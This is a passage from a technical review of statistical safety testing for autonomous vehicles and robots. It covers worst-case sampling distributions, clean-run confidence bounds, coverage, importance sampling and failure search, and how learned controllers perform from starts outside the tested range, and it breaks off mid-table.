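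For example, suppose a car is tested at initial speeds from 10 to 30 m/s and fails only above 29. A uniform draw finds a failure 5% of the time. A triangular distribution with its peak at 20 m/s finds one 0.5% of the time, so the testers need ten times as many runs on average. If the failures were instead between 19.5 and 20.5 m/s, the triangular distribution would find them almost twice as often as the uniform one. A tester with no idea where the failures are has good reason to draw uniformly, because the chance of finding one is 5% in both cases.

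The result assumes nothing about the shape of the failure region, so it is a solid argument for uniform draws in a search. But it depends on how testers measure volume. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-case distribution is whichever one defines volume. If the second team measures volume in metres of stopping distance, the theorem supports drawing stopping distances uniformly.

The second result concerns a search for the worst performance in the box, such as the highest impact speed. If performance can't change faster than some fixed rate as the initial condition changes, uniform draws need the fewest samples to guarantee, with a stated confidence, that the worst run found is nearly as bad as the worst possible. This is because any non-uniform density is lower than the uniform density somewhere in the box, and the worst initial condition could be there.

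Even this minimum grows exponentially with the number of variables, as the size of a grid does. Software that switches abruptly from braking to not braking also breaks the assumption about the rate of change, because a tiny change in the initial conditions can then have a large effect. The next section covers how many clean runs are enough for a weaker claim.

### When uniform draws give the lowest probability of safety

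A different argument applies when testers want a failure probability but don't know the operating distribution. They could report the probability under the worst-case distribution. *The Uniform Distribution* (Barmish and Lagoa, 1997) proves that, under certain conditions, the worst case is the uniform distribution.

The theorem was developed for control systems with uncertain parameters, such as a spring whose stiffness varies between units. The choice of distribution can change the answer a good deal. In a later tutorial, *Distributionally Robust Monte Carlo Simulation*, Lagoa and Barmish (2002) calculate how strongly a mass on a spring responds to a slow push. The average response is about 2.31 when the stiffness is uniform between 0.2 and 0.8, but about 2.00 when it is tightly clustered around 0.5.

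For initial conditions, let $q_i$ be the amount by which variable $i$ differs from its nominal value, and let it range from $-r_i$ to $r_i$. The theorem considers a class $\mathcal{F}$ of distributions with these properties:

- The variables are independent.
- Each density is symmetric about the nominal value, so a deviation of $+3$ is as likely as one of $-3$.
- Each density never rises as the deviation grows.

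The class includes uniform distributions, triangular distributions, and normal distributions cut off at the ends of the range. The nominal value must be in the middle of the range.

The theorem also restricts the *safe set* $S$, which contains the starts that meet the requirement. It must be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two safe starts contains only safe starts. It must also be symmetric, meaning that if $q$ is safe then so is $-q$. Under these conditions:

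$$\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \Pr_f(q\in S) = \Pr_{\text{uniform}}(q\in S)$$

So a tester who draws uniformly gets the lowest probability of safety of any distribution in the class. If that probability is acceptable, so is the probability under every other distribution, and the tester doesn't need to know which one is right.

The proof is short in one dimension. A convex, symmetric safe set is an interval from $-a$ to $a$. Because the density never increases with distance from zero, its average over this interval is at least its average over the full range from $-r$ to $r$. The interval therefore has probability at least $a/r$, and exactly $a/r$ under the uniform distribution. If speed varies by up to 10 km/h from its nominal value and the car is safe within 8 km/h of that value, the probability of safety is 80% under a uniform distribution and 96% under a triangular one.

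With several variables, we can apply the argument to one variable at a time. Because the safe set is convex and symmetric, the chance of safety, averaged over the other variables, is symmetric about the remaining variable's nominal value and never rises as that variable moves away from it. Spreading the variable over a wider interval therefore cannot raise the chance of safety.

In their tutorial, Lagoa and Barmish apply the theorem to a control system with 12 uncertain coefficients. A classical result guarantees stability if no coefficient differs from its nominal value by more than 0.021, but they allow differences of up to 0.03. They replace the set of stable systems with a smaller set that is convex and symmetric, and draw a million samples uniformly. The estimated probability of stability is at least 0.9969 for every distribution in the class.

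#### Weaker conditions on the safe set

Safe sets are often lopsided, because driving too fast is more dangerous than driving too slowly. If the set is convex but not symmetric, the tutorial recommends keeping only the safe starts whose mirror image is also safe. If 0.1% of uniform draws fail, the mirror images of failing starts make up at most another 0.1% of the box. The remaining set is convex and symmetric, so no distribution in the class has a failure probability above 0.2%. For a system that rarely fails, lopsidedness therefore at most doubles the bound on the failure probability.

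The theorem also holds for safe sets that aren't convex if, for every safe start, the whole box between that start and the nominal one is safe. Lagoa and Barmish call sets with this property *unirectangular*. When speed is the only variable, the safe set has this property if the car is safe at the nominal speed and fails only above some higher speed.

With two variables, the box between a safe start and the nominal one can easily contain unsafe starts. For example, the nominal start might be 20 m/s with a gap of 60 metres. With the same brakes as before, a car at 30 m/s needs 90 metres to stop, so it is safe with a gap of 95 metres. But the box between these two starts includes 30 m/s with a gap of 60 metres, where the car crashes.

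A third version doesn't assume independence. It assumes instead that the density depends only on the distance from the nominal start and falls as that distance grows. The safe set then only needs to be *star-shaped*, meaning that the straight line from any safe start back to the nominal one stays safe. The fast car with the 95-metre gap meets this condition. But because the density must be the same in every direction, this version doesn't cover traffic in which fast cars tend to keep longer gaps. To measure distance, testers also have to decide how many metres of gap are equivalent to 1 m/s of speed.

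### When a narrower distribution is worse

If the safe set has none of these shapes, uniform draws over the full range may give too high a probability of safety. Lagoa and Barmish show this with an electronic circuit in which two capacitors have uncertain values and the output must never exceed 96.3 volts after a sudden change in the input. The circuit stays within this limit with probability 0.6912 when both values are drawn uniformly from their full ranges, but with probability 0.486 when both are drawn uniformly from narrower intervals around the same centre.

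The narrower distribution is in the class too, so a tester who used the full range would have missed the worst case. Each estimate came from 100,000 samples, so chance can't explain the gap. Zhang, Lagoa and Barmish (1998), in *Probabilistic robustness*, originally built the example to show that physical systems, not only mathematical constructions, can behave this way.

Barmish and Lagoa's *truncation principle* covers these cases. For any safe set, a tester needs to check only uniform distributions over intervals from $-t_i$ to $t_i$, with each $t_i$ between 0 and $r_i$, to find the worst distribution in the class. This is enough because every symmetric density that never increases away from its centre is a mixture of uniform densities of different widths. The probability of safety under the mixture is an average of the probabilities under its components, so at least one component gives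 a probability no higher than the mixture's.

The brakes of the faulty car from the first section fail between 43.2 and 43.7 km/h, so its safe set has a hole and isn't convex. Over the full range from 20 to 50 km/h, 1.7% of uniform draws fail. The narrowest interval with the same centre, 35 km/h, that contains the whole fault runs from 26.3 to 43.7 km/h, and 2.9% of uniform draws from it fail. If the fault were close to 35 km/h, a narrow enough distribution would make failures far more common.

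The worst width is easy to find for one variable. Lagoa and Barmish tried a grid of widths for two variables, but they note that this becomes impractical with many. A study with five starting variables would need a five-dimensional search, with a new estimate of the failure probability for each combination of widths it tried.

If the failure region, rather than the safe region, is convex and symmetric about the nominal start, the theorem implies that uniform draws give the lowest probability of failure in the class. Suppose two cars approach a crossing without reacting to each other, and collide if they arrive within half a second of each other. They collide 17% of the time if the difference in arrival times is uniform from −3 to 3 seconds, and 31% of the time if it has a triangular distribution over the same range, centred on zero. Testers often design an encounter so that a collision follows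 if nobody reacts, as Lee and colleagues did with their three aircraft. The nominal start is then dangerous, and spreading the draws evenly around it may make the system look safer.

For averages, the distribution that gives the highest value depends on how the quantity of interest curves as a variable changes. If it curves upwards, as stopping distance does with speed, the average over the class is highest under a uniform distribution, and if it curves downwards, the average is highest when the variable doesn't vary. In the tutorial's example of a network of nine resistors, holding three of them at their nominal values gave the highest average output, 0.1864, compared with 0.1554 when all nine varied uniformly.

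### Do vehicle starts meet the conditions?

Bai and colleagues object that safe sets are generally neither convex nor symmetric. The vehicle examples support this objection. The faulty brakes leave a hole in the safe set, and the crossing cars split it into two pieces, one for each order of arrival. Testers who treat the system as a black box usually can't check the shape of the safe set anyway, because they would need to know where the failures are, which is what the study is meant to find out.

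The assumptions about the distribution are just as doubtful. Speed and distance are rarely independent, because many drivers leave a longer gap when they drive faster. In the table below, an obstacle appears ahead of a car that brakes at 5 m/s². The cases differ only in how speed and gap are related. In all of them, the speed is uniform from 10 to 30 m/s and the gap is uniform from 20 to 100 metres.

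| Relation between speed and gap | Runs that end in a collision |
|---|---|
| Independent | 31% |
| Gap rises steadily with speed, from 20 to 100 m | 0% |
| Gap falls steadily with speed, from 100 to 20 m | 38% |

Independent draws could therefore make this car look much more dangerous than it is, or somewhat safer. Stefani and colleagues check whether data are representative by comparing each variable separately with its intended distribution, so their check would give the same result for all three rows. In a separate step, they check whether the relevant combinations of variables are present.

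Recorded starts preserve such relations. *TerraZero* (2026), a driving simulator for training, can place vehicles at random or copy their positions, headings and speeds from logs. The logged starts are less varied, but they produce coherent traffic that random placement rarely would, such as a car already at highway speed in a merge lane. This suggests testing with both kinds of start, because random placement may produce a dangerous combination that nobody has recorded. *Orthounimodal Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) develops worst-case theory for several variables jointly. Its building blocks are again uniform distributions, but no longer only over boxes.

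Real initial conditions may also cluster near one end of their range. People waiting to cross a road usually stand at the kerb, and in the invented town from the first section the lowest speed is the most common. If speeds instead became steadily more common from 10 to 30 m/s, a car that fails above 25 m/s would fail 44% of the time, compared with 25% under a uniform distribution. The theorem does not cover such a distribution because it is outside the class.

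*Probabilistic enhancement of classical robustness margins* (2000) relaxes this condition to allow lopsided distributions with a single peak. If the safe set is convex, testers need to check only a finite number of truncated uniform distributions. With one variable and a peak at the nominal value, the worst case is a uniform distribution over the more dangerous half of the range. For the same car with a nominal speed of 20 m/s, this distribution covers speeds from 20 to 30 m/s and doubles the failure probability to 50%. But if the peak can be anywhere, nearly all the starts could be close to 30 m/s, and the car would nearly always fail.

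The class of distributions must be restricted in some way. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* that, for image classifiers exposed to random noise, allowing every noise distribution reduces the guaranteed robustness to the result for the single worst noise pattern. The noise is a disturbance rather than a start, but the same mathematics applies: if even one start in the box fails, a distribution that always produces that start has a failure probability of 100%.

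Wang and colleagues also describe the uniform and normal distributions common in their field as merely illustrative. In one of their experiments, a classifier stayed correct 97% of the time under uniform noise, but only 76% of the time under a distribution they had trained to cause errors. Across all 12 combinations of classifier and image set, uniform noise produced higher robustness than normal or Laplace noise, which are both bell-shaped. If Barmish and Lagoa's theorem applied, uniform noise would produce the lowest robustness, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must fail in these experiments. A tester who assumes that uniform draws are the cautious choice could therefore overestimate a vehicle's robustness.

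Even when every condition holds, the theorem applies only inside the box, because every distribution in the class assigns zero probability to starts outside it. The car in the first section has zero probability of failure under all of these distributions, but it hits the pedestrian in about 21% of approaches in the town.

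## What runs inside the sampled range can establish

Suppose the testers have chosen a range and a distribution, run the system from many random starts, and seen no failures. They can put an upper limit on the failure probability, but they can't conclude that it is zero.

### Counting clean runs

Let $P$ be the failure probability under the sampling distribution. Each independent run is clean with probability $1-P$, so the chance that $N$ runs are all clean is $(1-P)^N$. If $P$ were $\varepsilon$ or more, that chance would be at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. The testers pick a small number $\delta$ and do enough runs to bring the chance down to it:

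$$(1-\varepsilon)^N \le \delta \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad N \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

After enough clean runs, testers can claim with confidence $1-\delta$ that the failure probability is below $\varepsilon$. For a limit of 0.001 at 95% confidence, they need 2,995 clean runs, because $\ln 0.05/\ln 0.999 = 2{,}994.2$. The confidence describes the test procedure. A system that fails at least once in a thousand runs on average would pass this test at most 5% of the time.

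*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives a similar figure, 4,602 clean runs for a limit of 0.001 at 99% confidence. (The formula above gives 4,603. The paper's number matches a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely.) The paper lists two assumptions behind its figure. The check that decides whether a run failed must never be wrong, and testers must select each test case as often as it occurs in operational use. Testers who draw uniformly from a box usually don't meet the second assumption. Their limit is still valid, but only for uniform draws from that box.

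The runs also have to be independent of each other and of the system's design. If engineers adjust the software until it passes a fixed set of 2,995 starts, the formula no longer applies, because the software has been fitted to the test. If a run fails and the engineers fix the fault, the count goes back to zero, because the earlier runs tested a different system. If they leave the fault alone, they can still claim a failure probability below 0.001 at 95% confidence, provided it is the only failure in about 4,740 runs.

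When each run also draws new disturbances, the limit applies to the failure rate over starts and disturbances together. It doesn't show whether a system always fails from 0.05% of starts or fails 0.05% of the time from every start.

### Estimating a failure probability is more expensive

Testers may instead want to estimate the failure probability to within $\varepsilon$ in either direction. The Chernoff bound guarantees this with confidence $1-\delta$ after

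$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

runs. The square makes a great difference when $\varepsilon$ is small:

| $\varepsilon$ | Clean runs for a limit of $\varepsilon$, 95% confidence | Clean runs, 99.9% confidence | Runs to estimate within $\varepsilon$, 95% confidence | Runs to estimate, 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 688 | 18,445 | 38,005 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 6,905 | 1.8 million | 3.8 million |
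| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 69,075 | 184 million | 380 million |

Estimation takes more runs because the Chernoff bound has to hold for any failure probability, including one half, where results vary most from sample to sample. The bound is therefore a poor choice when no run fails. Corso and colleagues apply an equivalent inequality to that case and find that it requires 1.8 million clean runs, while the exact formula requires 2,995.

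Neither formula contains the number of starting variables, because both count only whether each run fails, as if it were a toss of a coin with an unknown bias.

Very low failure probabilities are still impractical to establish by sampling. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure probability is below one in a billion takes about 3 billion runs without a failure. A recent truck study, described below, took 26 hours for 2,000 runs, and at that pace 3 billion would take about 4,500 years. Bishop and colleagues describe a less demanding case, the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. The original requirement was a failure probability of at most 0.0001 per demand, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported it. Regulators accepted the system on a figure of 0.001, and later tests that were statistically representative of operation supported that figure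 with high confidence.

Bishop and colleagues also show how much the remaining doubt can matter. Suppose an engineer has confidence $1-x$ that the failure probability is below $y$, and makes no other claim about it. In the worst case, the system always fails if that limit is wrong, so the chance of failure on the next demand could be as high as $x + y - xy$. With 99% confidence in a limit of 0.001, this is about 0.011, eleven times the limit. Runs without failure make the worst case less extreme, because even one rules out a system that always fails.

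### How large a failure region can be missed

In several dimensions, a failure region can be wide even when the failure probability is only 0.001. Suppose the system fails in a cube-shaped region that covers a quarter of each of five ranges. The region fills $(1/4)^5 = 1/1024$ of the box, or about 0.1%. In the crosswalk study's box, such a region could include every start in which the car is less than 30.6 metres from the crosswalk and faster than 45 km/h, with the pedestrian's two coordinates and walking speed each in one quarter of their range. Few engineers would call that a corner case, yet 2,995 uniform runs would have a 5.4% chance of missing it entirely. With ten variables, a region that fills the same share of the box could cover half of every range.

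Testers who worry about such regions often aim for *coverage*, which means leaving no large part of the box untested. The simplest way is to test a grid of points. With five variables, a grid has 32 points at two values per variable, 243 at three, and the 100,000 mentioned earlier at ten. A grid over disturbances can be far too large to run. In the crosswalk study, two values for each of the six disturbance variables at each of the 50 time steps would give about $2 \times 10^{90}$ points.

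A grid and a random sample are good for finding different things. In the table below, the box has five variables, one of which is a speed from 20 to 50 km/h, and there are no disturbances. The grid has points one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way along each range.

| Failure region | Share of the box | Grid of 243 runs | 2,995 random runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of every range | 0.1% | always finds it | miss it 5.4% of the time |
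| Speeds from 43.2 to 43.7 km/h, with any other values | 1.7% | misses it | almost certainly find it |

The grid finds the compact region because it tests three values of each variable, and any interval that covers a quarter of a variable's range contains at least one of them. It misses the larger region because it tests only three speeds, 27.5, 35 and 42.5 km/h, while the random runs test 2,995. With ten variables, the same kind of grid needs 59,049 runs to guarantee finding a region that covers a quarter of every range, and 2,995 random runs would miss that region 99.7% of the time.

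Corso and colleagues describe two ways to measure coverage. *Dispersion* is the radius of the largest ball in the box that contains no sample, so it measures the biggest gap. *Star discrepancy* measures how unevenly the samples are spread. It is the largest difference, across parts of the box, between a part's share of the samples and its share of the volume.

Reducing dispersion takes many more runs as the number of variables grows. If no start may be further than $r$ from a sample, balls of radius $r$ around the samples must cover the box. In $d$ dimensions the volume of each ball is proportional to $r^d$, so halving the largest gap takes about $2^d$ times as many runs. With five variables this is a factor of 32, and with twenty it is about a million. Placing the samples better can't avoid this growth, because it follows from the volumes. Even when the gaps are small, testers can't rule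 out a failure between samples unless they know how quickly the outcome can change there.

The largest gap is hard to calculate in many dimensions, so researchers often use an average instead. They lay a grid of $n$ points over the box with spacing $g$, and measure the distance $d_j$ from each grid point to the nearest sample:

$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\min(d_j,\, g)}{g}$$

The score is 1 when every grid point has a sample, so it depends on the grid. The invented car's 31 runs at whole numbers of km/h score 1 on a grid spaced at 1 km/h, but the brakes might still fail between 43.2 and 43.7 km/h.

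### Counting steps instead of runs

Akella and Ames (2022), in *A Barrier-Based Scenario Approach to Verify Safety-Critical Systems*, try to get more evidence out of each run. They score the system at every time step with a *barrier function* $h$, which is zero or more as long as the state is acceptable. For small robots sharing a floor, $h$ is the shortest distance between any two of them, minus the distance they have to keep. The method works as follows:

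1. Draw starts, and parameters such as the robots' goals, uniformly from the set where $h \ge 0$.
2. Run the system from each start and record its state at regular intervals, up to step $K$.
3. Find the largest number $\gamma$ for which $h(x_{k+1}) \ge \gamma\,|h(x_k)|$ holds at every recorded step from a state $x_k$ to the next state $x_{k+1}$.

If $\gamma$ is negative, the system broke its requirement in at least one run. If $\gamma$ is zero or more, $h$ never fell below zero in any run, and Akella and Ames's theorem gives confidence $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$ that a new run stays safe for $K$ steps with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.

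This is the clean-run formula again, with starts and parameters drawn uniformly from all those with $h \ge 0$. If the robots spend most of their working time crowded into one corner, the guarantee doesn't apply to the starts typical there. The theorem also assumes that nothing random happens after the start.

Here $N$ counts steps rather than runs. Akella and Ames simulated three robots from 100 random starts for 100 steps each, so they set $N$ to 10,000. They found $\gamma \approx 0.953$, with a failure probability below 0.0014 at a confidence of $1-10^{-6}$. They also tested a real four-legged robot walking among four obstacles. Fifty runs of 150 steps, or 12.5 minutes of data, gave an upper bound of 0.0019 on the failure probability.

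These limits are too low because the theorem behind them assumes independent samples, and the steps within a run are not independent. Suppose a system fails from 1% of starts. It would pass all of 100 random runs 37% of the time, and the method would then give an upper limit of 0.14% on its failure rate, with near certainty. If we count the 100 runs as 100 samples, the limit at the same confidence is 13%, almost a hundred times as high. For the four-legged robot, counting runs instead of steps gives a limit of 24%.

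Akella and Ames checked the simulation result with 50,000 further runs and estimated a failure probability close to zero. Those runs, rather than the original 100, provide good evidence about the simulator. When they ran the physical robots from 100 random starts, one run broke the distance requirement. In 400 more runs, no step was worse than the worst one in the first 100, but some of those runs could still have broken the requirement by a smaller amount.

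### Searching for rare failures

Random draws are inefficient when failures are rare. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 0.00036 for the controller of a four-legged robot. At that rate, seeing one failure takes about 2,800 uniformly sampled runs on average, and seeing a hundred takes about 280,000. If the physical robot failed equally often, 50 trials would have a 98% chance of showing no failures.

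A guided search can find failures that random runs miss. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* tests the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs with random noise, which supports a collision probability below 0.0015 at 95% confidence. A simple driving model, of the kind most earlier research used, collided in 40.1% of its runs.

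The researchers then trained two searches on 1,000 runs each and evaluated them on 300 more. Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of them. The other method, which trains a neural network to generate dangerous noise patterns, caused collisions in nine runs (3.1%). Those nine were much more plausible than the collisions from adaptive stress testing, with an average log-likelihood of −1,491 under the noise model, compared with −2,870. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision, and the paper attributes the other five to the planner.

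As in the crosswalk study, these percentages measure how good each search is at causing collisions, so they don't contradict the 2,000 clean runs.

The study also varied the start by making the cut-in distance 5 metres longer or shorter. The trained stress test still caused a collision in all 100 runs at each distance. This is a useful result about the search, but it covers only three versions of one manoeuvre.

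#### Correcting for the search

*Importance sampling* turns the results of a biased search into a failure probability. Let $p$ be the distribution that the testers want to make a claim about, such as the uniform distribution over their box. They draw from a different distribution $q$, called the *proposal*, which produces more failures. Each failure then counts in proportion to how likely it is under $p$ compared with $q$:

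$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbb{1}\{\text{run } i \text{ fails}\}$$

The car whose brakes fail between 43.2 and 43.7 km/h fails in 1.7% of runs when speeds are drawn uniformly from 20 to 50 km/h. If the testers suspect a problem near 43.5, they can draw half of their speeds from 43 to 44 and the other half from the whole range. Then 26% of runs fail, but each failure has a weight of only 0.065. The estimate averages $0.258 \times 0.0645 = 0.0167$, which is the correct failure rate, and it needs about one-twentieth as many runs to reach the same precision.

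If the testers had suspected 30 to 31 km/h instead, they would still have found the fault with the half of their draws that came from the whole range. Failures would have appeared at half the rate of uniform draws, each with a weight of 2, so the testers would have needed twice as many runs. But if they had drawn every speed from 30 to 31 km/h, they would have seen no failures and estimated a probability of zero. Corso and colleagues state the general condition that $q$ must be positive wherever $p$ is positive and the system fails. The ideal proposal draws only failures, in proportion to $p$, but testers would already need to know the failure region to construct it.

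Mixing in some draws from $p$ is known as a *defensive mixture*. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use one to test whether a set of starts is safe. If a share $\alpha$ of the draws comes from the suspected region, no weight can exceed $W = 1/(1-\alpha)$. This lets them prove an upper limit on the failure probability with confidence $1-\beta$:

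$$\hat P + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\,W$$

Here $\hat V$ is the variance of the weighted results. In one test, a car has to brake behind another. Dietrich and colleagues calculated which starting conditions would be safe with brakes that deliver 8 m/s², drew uniformly from that set, and then simulated a car whose brakes deliver only 3 m/s². As $N$ grew, the gap between their limit and the true failure probability shrank roughly in proportion to $1/N$, compared with about $1/\sqrt N$ for a limit from plain random draws.

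The advantage depends on finding failures. If no run fails, the first two terms are zero. Reaching a limit of 0.001 at 95% confidence then takes about 17,200 runs when half of the draws come from the suspected region, compared with 2,995 for plain uniform draws.

A run's weight has one factor if the search chooses only the initial conditions, and one more for every time step if it also chooses the disturbances. If the noise at each of 50 steps is 10% more likely under $q$ than under $p$, those 50 factors multiply to 0.0085. Small differences per step produce very unequal weights, so a few heavily weighted runs can dominate the estimate.

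#### Learning where the failures are

To choose a good proposal, testers often fit a *surrogate model*, a fast approximation that predicts the outcome of a run from its start. Moss and colleagues use a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction and its uncertainty at every point. In each round they pick three new starts: one where the prediction is most uncertain, one near the predicted edge of the failure region, and one from inside that region. For the first two, they initially favour starts that are likely in operation, but this preference fades so that the search eventually spreads over the whole range.

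They applied the method to the runway detector over glide slopes from 1 to 7 degrees and distances from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. Of 999 evaluations, 571 were failures. Random draws from the assumed operating distribution would have produced about six. To estimate the failure probability, they used the surrogate to predict the outcome at each point of a 500 by 500 grid and weighted the predictions by the operating distribution. The estimate was 0.0058 and had stabilized after about 400 evaluations.

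An estimate that has settled can still be wrong if the surrogate has missed a failure region. Moss and colleagues tested the three parts of their method on an artificial problem with two separate failure regions. With 90 evaluations, only refining the edges of the regions gave an average error of 94% in the failure probability. Only exploring where the model was uncertain gave 4.4%, and using all three parts together gave 3.6%. The same check isn't possible for the runway detector because its true failure probability is unknown. Moss and colleagues emphasise that their estimate of 0.0058 for the detector depends heavily on the operating distribution they assumed.

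Newer methods need fewer runs. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) uses the same runs to train both the surrogate and the proposal, while earlier methods used a separate set for each.

Some testers care more about the edge of the failure region than about its probability. Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, looks for *performance boundaries*, where a small change in the test setup causes a large change in what the vehicle does. In a simple example, a vehicle has to reach a goal and then a recovery point, and the tester varies the position of one obstacle. Depending on that position, the vehicle reaches both points, only one, or neither. The search collects pairs of nearly identical setups with different outcomes. Mullins used it to plan field trials of an underwater vehicle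 at a US naval testing facility. Each trial there is expensive, and the testers would learn little from a setup far from any boundary.

#### Following the gradient

If the simulator isn't a black box, a search can also calculate the direction of failure. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) does this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which builds a chain of samples, each starting from the previous one, and uses gradients to make large moves towards likely failures. In this paper, each sample is a whole sequence of disturbances, and the initial conditions are not sampled.

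They want to sample from the distribution of runs given that the run fails. Under this distribution every safe run has probability zero, so a chain that begins at a safe run has no slope to follow. They therefore smooth the edge. If $\Delta(s)$ is the distance by which run $s$ avoided failure, they score the run by

$$\log \mathcal{N}(\Delta(s)\mid 0, \epsilon) + \log p(s)$$

The first term is the log density of a narrow normal distribution with variance $\epsilon$, and it rises as the run gets closer to failing. A single chain tends to keep sampling one kind of failure, so they run 10 to 30 chains from different starting points.

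They tested three systems: a neural network that balances a pendulum, a simple driving model approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk, and a lunar lander with noisy instruments. They compared their method with random draws and with Particle Gibbs, a Markov chain method that uses no gradients. They scored coverage by applying the average-dispersion formula above to the disturbances that led to failure.

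| System | Method | Samples that failed | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 98% | 0.75 |
| | Particle Gibbs | 0.02% | 0.0002 |
| | Random draws | 0.3% | 0.024 |
| Car | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 78% | 0.02 |
| | Particle Gibbs | 17% | 0.00001 |
| | Random draws | 0.05% | 0.000000001 |
| Lander | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 16% | 0.21 |
| | Particle Gibbs | 0.024% | 0.003 |
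| | Random draws | 0.003% | 0.00002 |

The wider coverage revealed kinds of failure that the other methods missed. For the car, random draws and Particle Gibbs found only collisions caused by sensor noise. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also found collisions in which the pedestrian changed course, including extreme cases where the pedestrian walked into the stopped car. The pendulum's controller turned out to be weaker on one side, because less unusual disturbances were enough to make the pendulum fall that way.

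The method has to compute gradients through both the simulator and the controller, which rules out most commercial software. It also doesn't estimate the probability of failure, because it samples only from the failures.

### Why no search reaches outside its range

All of these methods take the range as given. A better search finds the failures inside it with fewer runs but can't find any outside it. For example, Moss and colleagues' search could never find a runway that the detector misses from 5 nautical miles away.

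Testers can search beyond the sampled range, but failures found there don't affect an estimate made for the original distribution. Suppose the testers of the invented car, this time with working brakes, search speeds from 20 to 70 km/h. The car hits the pedestrian at any speed above 51.6 km/h, so 37% of uniform draws end in a collision. If the testers still want the failure probability for uniform draws between 20 and 50 km/h, $p$ is zero at every speed where the car fails. Each collision therefore has a weight of $0/q = 0$, and the estimate is exactly zero.

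That estimate is correct for the distribution they asked about. The collisions are also real, so the testers should report them separately, with the speeds at which they happened.

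## How systems have performed from starts outside the tested range

Running a system outside its sampled range is the direct way to learn what it does there. Researchers have mostly done this with learned controllers, neural networks that learn to act from practice or demonstrations. They usually test these controllers from nearly the same starts used in training, so a high score doesn't show whether the controllers work from other starts.

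### Stretching the starts of a simulated arm

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) ran an early experiment of this kind in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*. In one of their tasks, Thrower, a controller learns by reinforcement learning to make a simulated arm throw a ball into a box. The simulator draws each variable of the start uniformly from a fixed range. A number called a random seed determines the draw, so a controller trained with five seeds has practised from only five starts.

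After training, they tested each controller on 100 test seeds and multiplied every start by a factor $m$:

$$s_0' = m\,s_0$$

If a variable originally ranged from −1 to 1, then with $m = 20$ it ranges from −20 to 20, and only one draw in 20 falls in the original range. The table gives the average total reward, where values closer to zero are better.

| Training starts | $m=1$ | $m=5$ | $m=10$ | $m=20$ | $m=100$ |
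|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −101.1 | −95.5 | −97.2 | −101.1 | −110.3 |
| 2 | −74.6 | −77.9 | −78.4 | −78.4 | −84.8 |
| 5 | −52.8 | −53.6 | −54.7 | −53.9 | −64.5 |
| 10 | −53.7 | −53.7 | −54.1 | −56.7 | −70.7 |
| 100 | −49.7 | −49.2 | −51.4 | −50.3 | −58.9 |

The number of training starts mattered much more than how far the range of starts was stretched. A controller trained from a single start did badly even at new starts from the original range, and training from five starts roughly halved its losses. With 100 training starts, stretching the range by a factor of 20 changed the average by less than a point, and only a factor of 100 did clear harm.

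Performance outside the original range isn't always poor. But these results are average rewards, not failure rates, and the average can be good even if the arm misses completely from a few starts. The paper also doesn't give the width of the original ranges. If they were tiny, starts twenty times as far out may still be close to the centre. Differences of a few points may be due to chance, since the controller with one training start scored better at $m=5$ than at $m=1$.

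Sensor noise hurt performance far more. When Zhang and colleagues added random noise with a variance of 0.2 to the controller's observations, the average for the controller trained from 100 starts fell from −49.8 to −93.7, almost as bad as the average for the one trained from a single start.

### How LIBERO fixes its starts

Larger and more recent tests come from robot manipulation. LIBERO, a benchmark from 2023, has a simulated robot arm carry out 40 tabletop tasks, such as putting a tin of alphabet soup in a basket. The tasks come in four suites of ten, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Researchers use them to compare *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce the arm's movements. Most of these models learn from demonstrations of the same 40 tasks.

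The standard test runs each task 50 times, for 2,000 runs in total. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that these runs have the same instructions, scenery, objects and success criteria as the training data. Only the initial arrangement of the objects differs, and they describe that difference as visually imperceptible. The test therefore samples only starts close to those used in training.

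The LIBERO-PRO benchmark moves the objects to clearly different places. It can also change the objects' appearance, the wording of the instruction, the task or the scenery. It keeps only changes that leave the task physically possible.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, built a larger set of 10,030 test variants, each of which changes one of seven things:

- The robot's start, by altering the arm's joint angles.
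- The layout, by moving the target object or adding others that the task doesn't need.
- The camera's position, distance or direction.
- The lighting.
- The background textures.
- The quality of the camera image, for example by blurring it.
- The wording of the instruction.

Robot starts and object positions are initial conditions in the sense used so far. The other changes affect the surroundings or the information the model receives, so their results need to be considered separately.

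### Changed robot and object positions

Ma, Chen and colleagues (*RoboSeed*, 2026) tested a newer model, ABot-M0, on all 10,030 variants. They had trained it on LIBERO and didn't retrain it for the changes. The table compares its percentage of successful runs with those of four of the models in the LIBERO-Plus study.

| Model | Standard LIBERO | Changed robot start | Changed object layout |
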